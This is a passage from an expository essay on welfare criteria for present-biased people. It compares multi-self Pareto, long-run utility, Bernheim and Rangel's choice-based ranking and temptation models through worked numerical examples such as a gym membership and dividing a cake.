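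V is one of many ways to weight the selves. Moving from H to E adds 1 to the utility of the period-1 self, takes 1 from the period-2 self and adds 10 to the period-3 self. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, H therefore has the higher total only if w₂ is larger than w₁ + 10w₃. That is a heavy weight for the self who has to exercise, but someone who assigns it still respects every agreement among the selves. The Pareto criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

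An outcome is efficient by a criterion if no available outcome is better by that criterion. An outcome with the highest V must be Pareto efficient, because anything that dominated it would have a higher V. But a Pareto efficient outcome need not have the highest V. In the gym example, H is Pareto efficient because nothing dominates it, yet E has a higher V. Two articles seem at first to contradict this. One of them, *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences* (Kang, 2015), states that efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion. The gym example shows that this implication cannot hold for every set of outcomes that one person might face.

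Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, make a similar claim about efficiency for a wider class of discounting. They also describe their result as showing that Pareto-improving policies improve a person's "normative preferences". For the β-δ model, this second claim follows directly from the weighted sum. A designer can rely on it without assuming that every Pareto-efficient plan is also best by V.

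### When every self prefers the patient plan

In Caliendo and Findley's fruit-tree example, the selves agree on the patient plan more easily when the same temptation recurs more often. If ripe fruit is worth twice as much as unripe fruit and there are T dates, every self prefers the patient plan to a sophisticated person's choices once β exceeds 1/T. With a β of 0.1, this agreement would require at least 11 dates.

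They find the same pattern when a person divides a cake over several days. The utility of a day's portion is its logarithm, so each extra bite on the same day adds less utility than the one before, and β reduces the weight of all later days equally. If β is 1/2 and the cake has to last four days, their formulas imply that a sophisticated person eats 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of it on successive days. The period-0 self would like equal portions of 25 percent. The selves on all four days also prefer equal portions to what actually happens, although the first day's self does so only narrowly, with a utility of −3.466 compared with −3.474.

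With three days, the first self would rather keep the half of the cake it gets. With two days, the sophisticated person does exactly what the first self wants, so any change would make that self worse off.

Every self prefers equal portions to the sophisticated person's split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but equal portions are no self's favorite plan. The first self, for example, would most like to eat 40 percent itself and limit each of the others to 20. Every self also prefers a split of 28, 24, 24 and 24 percent to the sophisticated person's split. The first self likes this split better than equal portions and the others like it less, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two. Caliendo and Findley's result supports moving toward the long-run plan, but it does not show that a planner should adopt that plan in full.

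Other work extends the pattern to saving. Borissov studies a "Kantian" policy, roughly the saving rate a person would choose if every future self had to follow it too. In several standard models, this rate is higher than the one a sophisticated person chooses, and the resulting path Pareto dominates theirs.

### How long the present lasts

The amount of disagreement also depends on how much time counts as now. The equations above can be rearranged to give

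Uₜ = βVₜ + (1 − β)uₜ

Each self's utility Uₜ is thus β times long-run utility Vₜ from that date, plus a premium on what happens in the current period. As periods get shorter, each contains less of the person's experience, so the premium shrinks. In the limit, where the present is only an instant, Uₜ equals β times Vₜ. Every self then ranks complete plans for the future by long-run utility, so the selves no longer disagree about welfare.

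This matters for the gym example, which treats the whole effort of 6 as falling in the present. Suppose the session lasts an hour and the present lasts a minute. At the start, the person counts the first minute's effort of 0.1 in full and the remaining 5.9 at half, for a total of 3.05. The benefit of 10 counts as 5, so they exercise. The period-2 self objects only if the present covers more than 40 minutes of the hour. A learner that assumes day-long periods because its data are daily may therefore report a conflict between selves that a finer division of time would remove.

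A person remains present-biased even when the present is short. They can still act on the premium at every instant, and someone who spends a little too much each minute will run down their savings as surely as someone who overspends once a day. But the person's selves no longer disagree about whether this is bad for them.

### What the selves feel about the past

So far each self has ignored the past. This is harmless for predicting choices, but it greatly affects what the selves agree about. Suppose a person has 12 units of food for three days, and their utility each day is the square root of what they eat. Let β and δ both be 1, so there is no present bias or discounting. Eating 4 units a day gives a utility of 2 each day. Starving for two days and eating everything on the third gives 0, 0 and about 3.46.

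The Pareto criterion cannot rank these plans. The first self prefers equal meals by 6 to 3.46, and the second by 4 to 3.46. But the last self prefers the other plan by 3.46 to 2, because the hunger is over by the third day. For any fixed stock that a person can save, consuming all of it in the last period is Pareto optimal, because any other plan leaves the last self with less.

In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) argue that this kind of disagreement, which they call retrospective time inconsistency, is common even among people who never abandon a plan. A person who discounts exponentially will follow through on today's plans for the future, but may later regret what they have already consumed. Their selves would agree about the whole of life only if each self weighted a period k years in the past by (1/δ)^k. A thirty-year-old would then care more about an apple eaten at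 age three than about one eaten today, and would care more about the old apple each year.

Caplin and Leahy find it more plausible that people discount the past. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than do it this evening, and memories fade with time, much as the future is less certain the further away it is. There are exceptions, such as an experience so good that a person is glad to remember it for years.

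If later selves see things differently, maximizing the first self's utility gives no weight to the others' utility. Caplin and Leahy call this standard practice the "dictatorship of the present". V follows it when β is 1, because V then puts zero weight on all later selves. With present bias, V gives later selves some weight but still gives the earliest self the most.

They show that giving weight to later selves generally makes a planner more patient than the first self, by an amount that depends on the weights. If someone has no present bias, ignores the past and discounts next year by 5 percent, a planner needs to give each later self only one-twentieth of the first self's weight to treat consumption in every year equally. Small changes in the weights can therefore have large effects on the plan, and the Pareto criterion allows all of these weights.

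Weighting all selves equally gives later periods more weight, because more of the selves care about them. In the gym example, the sum of U₁, U₂ and U₃ counts period 1 once, period 2 one and a half times and period 3 twice. These weights change if each self also counts past utility. The table compares selves who ignore past utility with selves who count it at half, the same fraction they apply to future utility.

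| Outcome | Selves 1, 2, 3 (past ignored) | Sum | Selves 1, 2, 3 (past at half) | Sum | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: buy and exercise | 21, 14, 20 | 55 | 21, 18.5, 26.5 | 66 | 33 |
| S: buy and skip | 19, 15, 10 | 44 | 19, 19.5, 19.5 | 58 | 29 |
| H: stay home | 20, 15, 10 | 45 | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 30 |

When the past counts at half, the sum is twice V, because each period gets full weight from its own self and half weight from each of the other two. V can therefore be justified by treating every self equally, without relying on a self in period 0. But this justification requires that δ be 1 and that people discount the past exactly as they discount the future. Caplin and Leahy find that when δ is below 1, weighting all selves equally favors the middle of life, which is closest in time to all the selves.

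Memory also changes what the selves agree on. H now strictly dominates S, because all three selves regret the wasted cost of joining. The period-2 self still prefers H to E, by 20 to 18.5. In the cake example, memory can eliminate agreement. If the second day's self values past pleasures as much as present ones, it prefers the sophisticated person's plan, because it remembers eating 40 percent of the cake. Caliendo and Findley find that under this assumption, with a β of 1/2, the cake must last eight days instead of four before all the selves prefer equal portions. Bernheim and Rangel reject any specific assumption about attitudes to the past. They favor a stricter version of the criterion, requiring agreement under a wide range of such attitudes.

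Caplin and Leahy describe two views of what a self's utility measures in these calculations. In the first view, which they trace to the economist William Stanley Jevons, Uₜ is the pleasure a person feels at date t, including the pleasures of anticipation and memory. Counting a good meal in several selves' utilities is then correct, because the person enjoys it several times. In the second, which they trace to Paul Samuelson, the person enjoys the meal only while eating it, and Uₜ is the opinion of a decision maker who weighs enjoyment at different dates.

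In the gym example, the period-2 self's value of 14 for exercising is either a level of happiness or a judgment about 4 units now and 20 later. If it is happiness, making that self worse off is a harm in itself. If it is a judgment, a planner who overrules it is only disagreeing with that self, and the harm to weigh is the effort of 6. An analyst who takes the second view might ignore the decision makers and add up what the person experiences at each date, which again gives V when δ is 1. Caplin and Leahy object that this separates welfare entirely from what people choose.

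### Selves who still have a choice

Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, thinks the usual version of the criterion relies on the preferences of the wrong selves. His example is a task that lowers utility by 1 when the person does it and raises it by 5 in the next period, with δ at 4/5. The table compares doing the task in period 1 with doing it in period 2, with the period 1 value first in each pair.

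| Self in | β = 1/2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 1.2, 0.96 | 2.4, 1.92 |
| Period 1 | 1, 1.2 | 3, 2.4 |
| Period 2 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Period 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

With present bias, the selves' preference switches every period. Even without present bias, the period-3 self prefers the later date because the benefit arrives that day. Asheim objects that these late comparisons involve different histories. In period 2, one person has already done the task while the other still has to do it, so neither faces a choice between the two dates.

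He proposes comparing strategies, which specify what the person would do in every situation they could reach. One strategy dominates another if, looking ahead from each such situation, the person is at least as well off with it, and better off in at least one. In the task example, only the selves in periods 0 and 1 can still choose between the dates. Without present bias they agree on period 1, so the criterion gives the same answer as ordinary economics. With present bias they disagree, so the criterion does not rank the dates.

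In the gym example, this version drops the period-3 self, who has nothing left to decide. Staying home still beats buying a membership and skipping. Buying and exercising remains unranked against staying home, because someone with a membership in period 2 would rather skip. But if the person can sign a binding contract in period 1, no self has to choose in period 2 whether to exercise. The period-1 self prefers the contract to staying home by 21 to 20, and signing it dominates. Asheim accepts this result, and considers it irrelevant that the person will regret the commitment when it binds, provided that every self up to the signing agreed to it.

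The same contract fails the ordinary criterion, which still counts the period-2 self's loss of 1. The two versions differ on whether a self's losses still count once it can no longer choose. Asheim's version favors the self who moves first, which is close to what critics dislike about the long-run criterion.

Asheim's criterion can also conflict with V. Suppose a person with a β of 1/2 makes a single decision, between 1 unit of utility now and 1.5 tomorrow. They prefer 1 now, since they value 1.5 tomorrow at only 0.75. Tomorrow's self has no choice to make, so Asheim's criterion ranks taking 1 now above waiting. V ranks waiting higher, and the ordinary Pareto criterion leaves the two unranked because taking 1 now would make tomorrow's self worse off.

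Asheim regards such conflicts as a reason to doubt V. In his task example, long-run utility is highest if the person always does the task immediately. But if the person must act with the same probability in every period until the task is done, every self who still faces it would prefer a probability of about 0.72. He argues that an analyst who respects the person's preferences cannot insist on a probability of 1. A defender of V will reply that every self puts the same weight on the present, so their agreement adds no independent support. Asheim mainly uses the criterion to compare people with different degrees of partial naivete.

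### Whether the winners could pay the losers

As O'Donoghue and Rabin complain, giving every self a veto leaves many outcomes unranked. Economists who study groups often respond to the same problem with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Rasmusen's *Internalities and Paternalism* (2012) applies the test to the selves of one person.

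In the gym example, exercising instead of staying home lowers the period-2 self's utility by 1 unit and raises the period-3 self's by 10. Suppose the person could spend some of period 3's income on a good dinner after exercising, which moves 4 units of utility from period 3 to period 2. The period utilities become 9, 8 and 16, and the selves' current utilities become 21, 16 and 16. All three selves then prefer exercising to staying home, which gives them 20, 15 and 10. Exercise therefore passes the test, even if the person never has the dinner.

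Rasmusen's smoking example shows that the test can support intervention even without present bias. A person earns the same income in each of three periods and cannot borrow. Smoking in period 1 gives 1 unit of pleasure and does harm in period 2. Suppose the harm is 1.2, the interest rate is 5 percent, β is 1 and δ is 0.8. The harm counts as only 0.96 in period 1, so the person smokes, and no earlier self objects.

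But suppose the period-2 self could pay the period-1 self half a unit of income to give up the pleasure, and each unit of income gives one unit of utility. After interest, the payment is worth about 0.48 in period 1. The period-1 self loses 1 unit of pleasure, receives 0.48, and values the later self's net gain of 0.7 at 0.56, so it is slightly better off. The period-0 self also gains. Rasmusen shows that the test supports a ban whenever the harm exceeds 1 plus the interest rate, regardless of β.

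The gain to the period-1 self comes from the payment, which works like a loan that no bank offers. Without the payment, the ban leaves that self worse off by 0.04 and lowers V. The test can thus approve a ban, when paired with a payment, that the long-run criterion would reject on its own. The ban and payment together raise V, as every Pareto improvement must.

The result also depends on which self controls the money. If the person could borrow freely, the period-0 self in Rasmusen's model would spend the income of all three periods, and the period-2 self would have nothing left to offer. The test would then support a ban only for someone with present bias. If the person is already saving for period 2, the period-1 self wants the money to stay there, so moving it back to period 1 would not compensate that self. Rasmusen finds it puzzling that someone might accept $3,000 from a stranger to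 stop smoking but refuse it from their future self, because they care about that self. He suggests instead measuring what each self would accept from, or pay to, an anonymous third party.

He also asks why a payment that nobody makes should justify anything. Suppose Smith has a dog but would prefer a cat, and Jones has a cat but would prefer a dog, so trading would help both. If Smith gives Jones his dog and gets nothing back, Smith has no pet, Jones has two animals that fight, and both are worse off. Similarly, every self agrees if an assistant arranges both the exercise and the dinner, but arranging only the exercise leaves the period-2 self with 14 instead of 15.

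## Judging welfare by unambiguous choice

The multi-self Pareto criterion needs a utility function for every self, and that function must include the self's attitude to the past, which no choice can reveal. Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that uses only choices and leaves options unranked when those choices conflict.

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) explains why he does not try to infer well-being from choices. Someone might share a prize equally with a partner because keeping it all would make them feel guilty. They might be happiest if somebody else imposed an unequal split, since they would then have the money without the guilt. But no choice can show this, because if they chose to let someone else impose the split, they would still be responsible for it and feel guilty. Bernheim therefore defines welfare by choice, and gives three possible justifications: choices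 may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of respecting them may improve government, or choice may deserve respect for its own sake.

### Choice situations and the welfare-relevant domain

In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that the analyst does not count as part of any option. Examples are the order of a list, a default setting and the date of the choice.

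Bernheim and Rangel separate options from conditions by asking what would change if a planner chose for the person. A car's color doesn't depend on who picks it, so the planner can ask which color the person would pick. But if the option were "skipping the gym, chosen by me in period 2", a planner could not provide it, and the person's own choices would offer no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the date of choice as a condition. If the person chooses differently at different dates, the planner has conflicting guidance about the same options.

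The analyst then decides which situations to learn from, and these make up the welfare-relevant domain. Suppose a person chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read the written part, most people would disregard the second choice.

Within the domain, x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. They need not choose x, because they may prefer some third option. The same idea can set limits on a value. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines someone whose price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is asked. If all of these choices deserve respect, the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, and the analyst does not narrow the range further.

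Under this approach, a reward learner uses the fitted β, δ and period utilities only to predict what the person would choose in unobserved situations. It does not have to decide whether β lowers the weight on the future or 1/β raises the weight on the present.

### Why P* never cycles or overrules a choice

Suppose P* ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. A person offered all three could not choose b, because a is available. Likewise, they could not choose c or a, so they would have to choose nothing. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that the domain contains at least one situation for every finite set of options, and that the person chooses something in each situation.

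The argument requires the domain to include the choice from all three options. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person offered two options at a time picks a over b, b over c and c over a, and picks a when offered all three. If the domain contains only the pairs, P* is cyclic. Adding the three-way choice breaks the cycle, because the person has now chosen each of a and c when the other was available, so P* leaves them unranked. P* still ranks a above b and b above c, so it is not always transitive, since transitivity would also put a above c. But a finite set always has at least one optimum, meaning an option that P* ranks nothing else above.

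If the person chooses y from some set in the domain, P* also cannot rank anything else in that set above y. So by the standard of P*, an assistant cannot improve on any choice the analyst has kept.

No other criterion with this property makes more comparisons. P* fails to rank x above y only if the person has chosen y somewhere with x available, so a criterion that did rank x above y would overrule that choice. Bernheim later used similar reasoning to show that P* is the only relation that has no cycles, ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and never declares a choice in the domain improvable.

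An option can be an optimum in a set even if the person never chooses it from that set. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* allows the judgment that taking nothing is best, since the shopper chose it from the full range, and also the judgment that strawberry is best, since the shopper chose it over each alternative when the decision was less overwhelming.

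### Present bias and decision trees

To apply P* to the β-δ model, Bernheim and Rangel treat a whole stream of consumption as one option. The ancillary condition is the decision tree, which fixes what the person can decide at each date and how each decision limits later ones. One tree might let a person commit in period 1 to exercising, while another makes them join first and decide about exercise later. The two trees can contain the same outcomes and still lead to different choices.

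Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 4 describes P* when the domain includes every conceivable tree. It assumes that people foresee their own later choices perfectly, so it covers sophisticated people only. Utility in a period is zero if the person consumes nothing and is never lower, and enough consumption can raise it to any level. Define

W₁ = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

The weights in W₁ shrink by a factor of βδ every period, whereas β applies only once in U₁. By the theorem, outcome C′ is unambiguously chosen over C″ exactly when W₁(C′) > U₁(C″).

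In the gym example, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. (Bernheim and Rangel state the result for δ below 1, but over a fixed number of periods their proof also works when δ is 1.)

| Outcome | Utility in periods 1, 2, 3 | W₁ | U₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: buy and exercise | 9, 4, 20 | 16 | 21 |
| S: buy and skip | 9, 10, 10 | 16.5 | 19 |
| H: stay home | 10, 10, 10 | 17.5 | 20 |

The highest W₁ is 17.5 and the lowest U₁ is 19, so P* ranks none of the pairs. It does not even rank staying home above buying a membership and skipping, although staying home gives at least as much utility in every period.

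H and S are unranked only if there is a tree in which a person who could have had H chooses S. The following example is built by the method in Bernheim and Rangel's proof. In period 1, the person can lock in S, which is worth 19 to them, or take the first step toward H, which gives a utility of 10 in that period. If they take that step, then in period 2 they can either continue with H, for 10 in each remaining period, or take a temptation that gives 15.2 immediately and nothing in period 3.

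The period-2 self values the rest of H at 10 + ½(10) = 15 and the temptation at 15.2, so it takes the temptation. The period-1 self foresees this and values the first step toward H at 10 + ½(15.2 + 0) = 17.6. This is less than the 19 it gets from locking in S, so the person locks in S.

Whether H was available in this tree is open to dispute. A sequence of decisions led to it, but the person knew they would not complete the sequence. Bernheim and Rangel count H as available because they regard the person as one decision maker who selects one stream of consumption in several steps. An analyst who took the separate selves more literally could say that the first self chose between S and the temptation, and that this choice reveals nothing about H.

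The same tree helps explain why W₁ is the right threshold. If the person takes the first step toward H, the period-2 self can always continue with H, so it will accept only outcomes that it values at 15 or more. Because no period utility is negative, those outcomes are still worth at least 15 when the future is not discounted. The period-1 self can therefore count on at least 10 + ½(15) = 17.5, which is W₁ for H, and will never choose an outcome that it values below 17.5. If joining lowered utility by more than 2.5 instead of by 1, S would be worth less than 17.5 in period 1, and P* would rank H above S.

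This guarantee would fail if period utility had no lower limit. A later self might then accept great future harm for a little immediate pleasure, and the first step toward a good outcome could turn out arbitrarily badly. Bernheim and Rangel note that if utility has no upper or lower limit, P* does not rank any two streams with positive consumption in every period.

The ranking therefore depends on how much better ordinary life is than the worst possible period. The baseline could be as low as 6 without the effort of exercising pushing utility below zero. At 6 instead of 10, a joining cost above 1.5 would be enough to put H above S. A learner that learns only the differences between the three outcomes could not determine which threshold applies.

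### How much P* leaves unranked

If β in the gym example were 0.7, the period-2 self would value exercising at 18 and skipping at 17, so the person would join and exercise without any commitment. All three selves would prefer E to both other outcomes, but P* would still rank no pair of outcomes, because the domain includes trees with temptations that the person may never face. As β rises toward 1, W₁ approaches U₁, and P* ranks E above S once β exceeds 0.8, E above H once it exceeds about 0.86, and H above S once it exceeds about 0.89.

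P* leaves even more pairs of plans unranked over longer horizons. Suppose that each period is a day, δ is 1 and β is 0.95 (a mild present bias), and that one plan gives a utility of 1 every day while a second gives a higher constant amount. For P* to rank the second plan above the first, it must give at least 11 percent more each day if the plans last a week, and 82 percent more if they last 30 days. Over a year, it must give more than 17 times as much. This is because W₁ for the second plan cannot exceed 20 times its daily utility, however long it lasts, while U₁ for the first keeps growing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

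Shorter periods make this worse. If β stays the same while periods shrink from days to hours, W₁ applies the extra discount 24 times as often. Under the Pareto criterion, however, shorter periods remove disagreement among the selves.

P* makes some comparisons that the usual Pareto criterion cannot. In the example of 12 units of food for three days, with daily utility equal to the square root of the amount eaten, the Pareto criterion could not rank equal meals above starving until the last day and then eating everything. P* ranks equal meals higher because, with β at 1/2, W₁ for equal meals is 3.5 and U₁ for the late feast is about 1.7. The last self's preference for the feast does not count, since by then the person can no longer choose equal meals.

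For similar reasons, P* can contradict the long-run criterion. In the single decision between 1 unit of utility now and 1.5 tomorrow, a person with a β of 1/2 always takes the 1. P* therefore ranks taking the 1 higher, as Asheim's criterion does, but V is higher for waiting. U₁ is never below W₁, so every improvement according to P* also improves things for the first self but need not raise V.

### Decisions settled at one date

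P* can rank more pairs of options if the analyst removes choices from the domain, because fewer remaining choices can conflict. One of Bernheim and Rangel's proposals is to keep only coherent choices. For a present-biased person, they keep decisions settled at one date with full commitment and drop those made in stages. The reasoning, which they find in much of the existing literature, is that a decision settled at one date expresses a single point of view, while a staged decision mixes several. Choices made at different dates can still conflict, and the analyst does not favor any date over another.

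In the gym example, a person can choose between E and H, or between H and S, only in period 1, because by period 2 they have either joined or not. The period-1 self values E at 21, H at 20 and S at 19, so P* now ranks E above H and H above S. But E and S both begin with joining, so a person can choose between them in either period. They would choose E in period 1 but S in period 2, by 15 to 14, so P* leaves that pair unranked.

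E is then the only optimum, because P* ranks H above S, E above H and nothing above E. But P* does not rank E against S. Oddly, this means that an assistant makes an improvement at each step if it replaces S with H and then H with E, but not if it replaces S with E directly. In period 2, a member can only choose between E and S, so P* gives the assistant no reason to encourage exercise.

Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 11 extends the result to a standard budget, in which a person divides fixed wealth among periods and may earn interest on savings. If utility is continuous and each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before, the only optimum is the plan that maximizes U₁. For any other plan, the first self prefers some alternative. If the two plans begin with the same consumption, the analyst can slightly change the alternative's first-period consumption and the first self will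 still prefer it. Only the first self can then choose between the two plans, so no later choice can contradict that preference.

With 12 units of food for three days and β at 1/2, U₁ is highest when the person eats 8 units on the first day and 2 on each of the others. The long-run criterion is highest at 4 units a day. The plans differ because U₁ adds a premium to V for the first period, which matters little when that period contains a small part of what is at stake. If the 12 units must instead last 30 equal periods, the first self takes about 12 percent of the food, and its plan is only about 1.5 percent worse by V than an equal division, compared with about 6 percent for three days. With 365 periods, the loss is below 0.2 percent.

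Bernheim and Rangel therefore say that this refinement supports the judgments behind the long-run criterion in some settings, if the first period is short. When much of the cost falls in the first period, the refinement and the long-run criterion can give different answers. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's report-writing task, the refinement selects the second Saturday, which the first Saturday's self prefers, while V selects the first Saturday.

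The start of the first period also matters. Suppose a learner recommends the first self's plan, and the person eats 8 units and has 4 left. If the learner restarts its analysis on day 2 and ignores what the person would have chosen on day 1, it will recommend 3.2 units that day and 0.8 the next, which is what a naive person does. If it keeps the day-1 choices in the domain, eating 2 units on each remaining day is still an optimum, but so is eating 3.2 and then 0.8.

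### Ignorance about the past

Theorem 12 connects the refinement to agreement among selves. Bernheim and Rangel first show that P* matches the strict Pareto criterion, in which every self must prefer the change. This holds if every set of options can occur under every ancillary condition and the person maximizes some utility under each. Choices over time fail the first requirement because nobody in period 2 can choose what happens in period 1, so the analyst does not know how the period-2 self would rank different pasts.

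To allow for this, Bernheim and Rangel add an arbitrary function of past consumption to each later self's current utility. They call a plan a robust multi-self Pareto optimum if, whatever form these functions take, no other plan is better for every self. By their Theorem 12, for any set of plans, these robust optima are exactly the optima under P* when the domain contains only decisions settled at one date.

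This is a demanding test of whether a plan is optimal, because a rival beats the plan if every self would prefer the rival under even one possible attitude to the past. In the gym example, the period-2 self prefers H to E by 1 unit. But E and H involve different pasts, and that self might look back on joining with more than 1 unit of satisfaction. All three selves would then prefer E, so E beats H. Attitudes to the past can't settle the choice between E and S, because those plans have the same past until period 2.

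The first self keeps its full influence because it has no past that the analyst could be ignorant of. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the robust criterion therefore leads back to judging welfare by U₁, even for people without present bias. Caplin and Leahy called this practice the dictatorship of the present.

The lack of evidence about later selves' attitudes to the past does not tell an analyst which welfare rule to use. Bernheim and Rangel's method, in effect, assumes that later selves might agree with the first and sets aside their objections. An analyst could instead require every self to agree under every possible attitude to the past. That rule could rank two plans only if they were identical until the last period. If they differed earlier, then for each plan there would be some attitude that made the next self prefer it.

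### Which choices belong in the domain

The gym example gives different answers for different domains.

| Choices in the domain | E and H | H and S | E and S | Optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision tree, with any other outcomes added | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | E, H, S |
| Every tree made only from E, H and S | Unranked | H better | Unranked | E, H |
| Decisions settled at any one date | E better | H better | Unranked | E |
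| Decisions settled in period 1 | E better | H better | E better | E |

In the second row, H beats S because there are no extra temptations. The first step toward H always leads to H, so the first self never takes S instead. But the person chooses H over E if joining would leave them free to skip, and E over H if they can commit to exercise. The optima in this row are the outcomes that no other outcome Pareto dominates.

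The person's preferences are the same in every row, so a learner could estimate them perfectly and still give any of these answers, depending on which choices its designer kept. An analyst who trusted only on-the-spot choices between E and S would rank S higher.

P* can overrule a choice that the analyst has excluded from the domain, because the guarantee against overruling covers only the choices that remain. In the original gym decision, for example, a sophisticated person stays home. The third and fourth rows exclude that decision, and P* then ranks E above the outcome the person chose.

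Bernheim and Rangel's best-supported reason for dropping a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as in the dark room example. Naive forecasts raise the same issue, but they do not justify dropping all staged decisions, because Theorem 4 already assumes perfect foresight. The coherence refinement needs other support. Bernheim and Rangel admit that any behavior looks coherent if an analyst considers a narrow enough part of it, and they cannot say in general how narrow is too narrow. Asking people which of their choices should count does not help, because their answer is also a choice made at a particular date.

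Bernheim and Rangel reach the same refined ranking in a different way. They keep only one-time choices between two options because, they argue, people understand simple decisions better. Evidence might support this refinement, since a designer could test whether people misjudge their options more often when they decide in stages. But if a person understands a staged decision perfectly, its complexity is no reason to exclude it.

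### Does P* assume a hidden rational self?

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the whole framework in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. He criticizes what he calls the New Consensus, the idea that people whose choices conflict still have consistent "latent" preferences that could serve as a measure of welfare. He argues that this idea treats each person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes. Thoma (2020) summarizes his case and replies to it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*.

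Sugden recognizes that Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that everyone has such preferences. But he points out that they rank two options only when the person's choices, as purified by the analyst, do not vary with context. In his view, P* serves as an incomplete latent preference. He proposes ranking sets of options instead of outcomes, and he counts any strict expansion of what a person can choose as an improvement.

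Thoma agrees that latent preferences are problematic, whether they are understood as actual states of mind or as what a person would want under ideal conditions. If they are actual states of mind, people act against their own better judgment whenever their choices depart from the standard model, which is implausible as a general account. If they are what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who already had all publicly available information might have no wish to read or learn, but we can't infer from this whether reading serves their interests today.

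She thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's framework avoids the dilemma if welfare does not rest on preferences between options. On the reading she defends, people start from more basic attitudes about what matters to them and reason from those attitudes to preferences. This reasoning can go wrong, but the analyst should discard only choices that are clearly mistakes. The remaining choices may still conflict, in which case it may be indeterminate which option serves the person's interests better. P* does not require an underlying preference that is complete and consistent.

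Her reading draws on Bernheim's later work. By 2016, he had changed some of his views and given the framework a new foundation. His 2008 lecture had defined welfare by choice instead of well-being. He now argued that choices deserve respect because each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, at least when we understand what our options lead to. He distinguished direct judgments, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those things. Someone who picks a box of pears because they misremember it as holding bananas has made a poor indirect judgment, but their direct judgment, that they want bananas, is sound.

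He also came to doubt that people always have complete preferences. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, without an overall feeling that combines the three. People weigh these feelings against each other only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. So when two choices conflict, neither is necessarily a mistake.

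This is a good answer to the charge that P* requires a hidden rational self. The definition of P* does not mention one, and P* leaves options unranked when the person's choices between them conflict. Sugden can still object to purification, but removing a choice because the person misread the options assumes much less about their psychology than reconstructing what they would want if they were fully rational.

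The answer does not protect the coherence refinement, and without that refinement P* does not recommend exercise in the gym example. The refinement removes decisions because they mix several points of view, even when the person makes no mistake. Preferring choices that express one coherent point of view comes close to the assumption that Sugden criticizes. On Thoma's reading, a sophisticated person's staged decisions should stay in the domain, since that person knows what joining, skipping and staying home involve. If the domain then includes every conceivable tree, P* ranks none of the three outcomes. If it includes only trees made from E, H and S, P* ranks staying home above paying for a membership and skipping, but does not determine whether the person should exercise.

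## The case against ranking a person's selves

Each criterion discussed so far treats a person's conflicting choices as conflicting judgments of the same outcomes and provides a rule for handling the conflict. Some critics deny that there is a conflict, while others accept that there is one but deny that an economist or an assistant should settle it.

### One preference over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. The beta-delta model would give her two selves who disagree. Gul and Pesendorfer give her a single preference, which ranks menus (the sets of options she might face at lunchtime) instead of meals. She most prefers a menu with only the vegetarian dish. A menu with both dishes comes next, because she can resist the hamburger but finds resisting unpleasant.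 A menu with only the hamburger comes last.

Let u be commitment utility, which ranks options when the person has only one available, and let v be temptation utility, which measures how strongly each option tempts them. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the option they choose.

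Suppose the person in the gym example has joined and it is now period 2. Exercising gives 4 more units of long-run utility than skipping, so let u be 4 for exercising and 0 for skipping. Let v be 0 for exercising and 3 for skipping.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise only | 4 | 0 | 4 | Exercises |
| Exercise or skip | 4 | 3 | 1 | Exercises |
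| Skip only | 3 | 3 | 0 | Skips |

The person exercises in both of the first two rows, but the second menu is worth only 1 because resisting the temptation to skip lowers its value by 3. If v for skipping were 5 instead, the person would skip, and the second menu would be worth 0, the same as a menu without exercise.

A beta-delta learner that reports V has no term for this cost. It values the workout at 4 whether the person had already ruled out skipping or had to fight the urge to stay in. It can also mispredict behavior. Suppose joining costs 1.5 units. Joining with both options open is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, compared with 0 for not joining, so the person doesn't join. They decline because going would be such a struggle, and they would use a free membership if they had one. But a beta-delta learner can fit the same choice by modeling them as expecting to skip, and it would then predict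 that they would waste the free membership.

Beta-delta behavior is a limiting case of this model. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that if v becomes large enough relative to u, and the person has finitely many options, they always choose whatever tempts them most. Because they never resist, they lose no utility to self-control. Allowing for self-control also helps explain how people hold their savings. Gul and Pesendorfer report that the beta-delta model predicts people will hold only liquid assets or only illiquid ones, while the temptation model allows the mixture people actually hold.

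### What the menu model recommends

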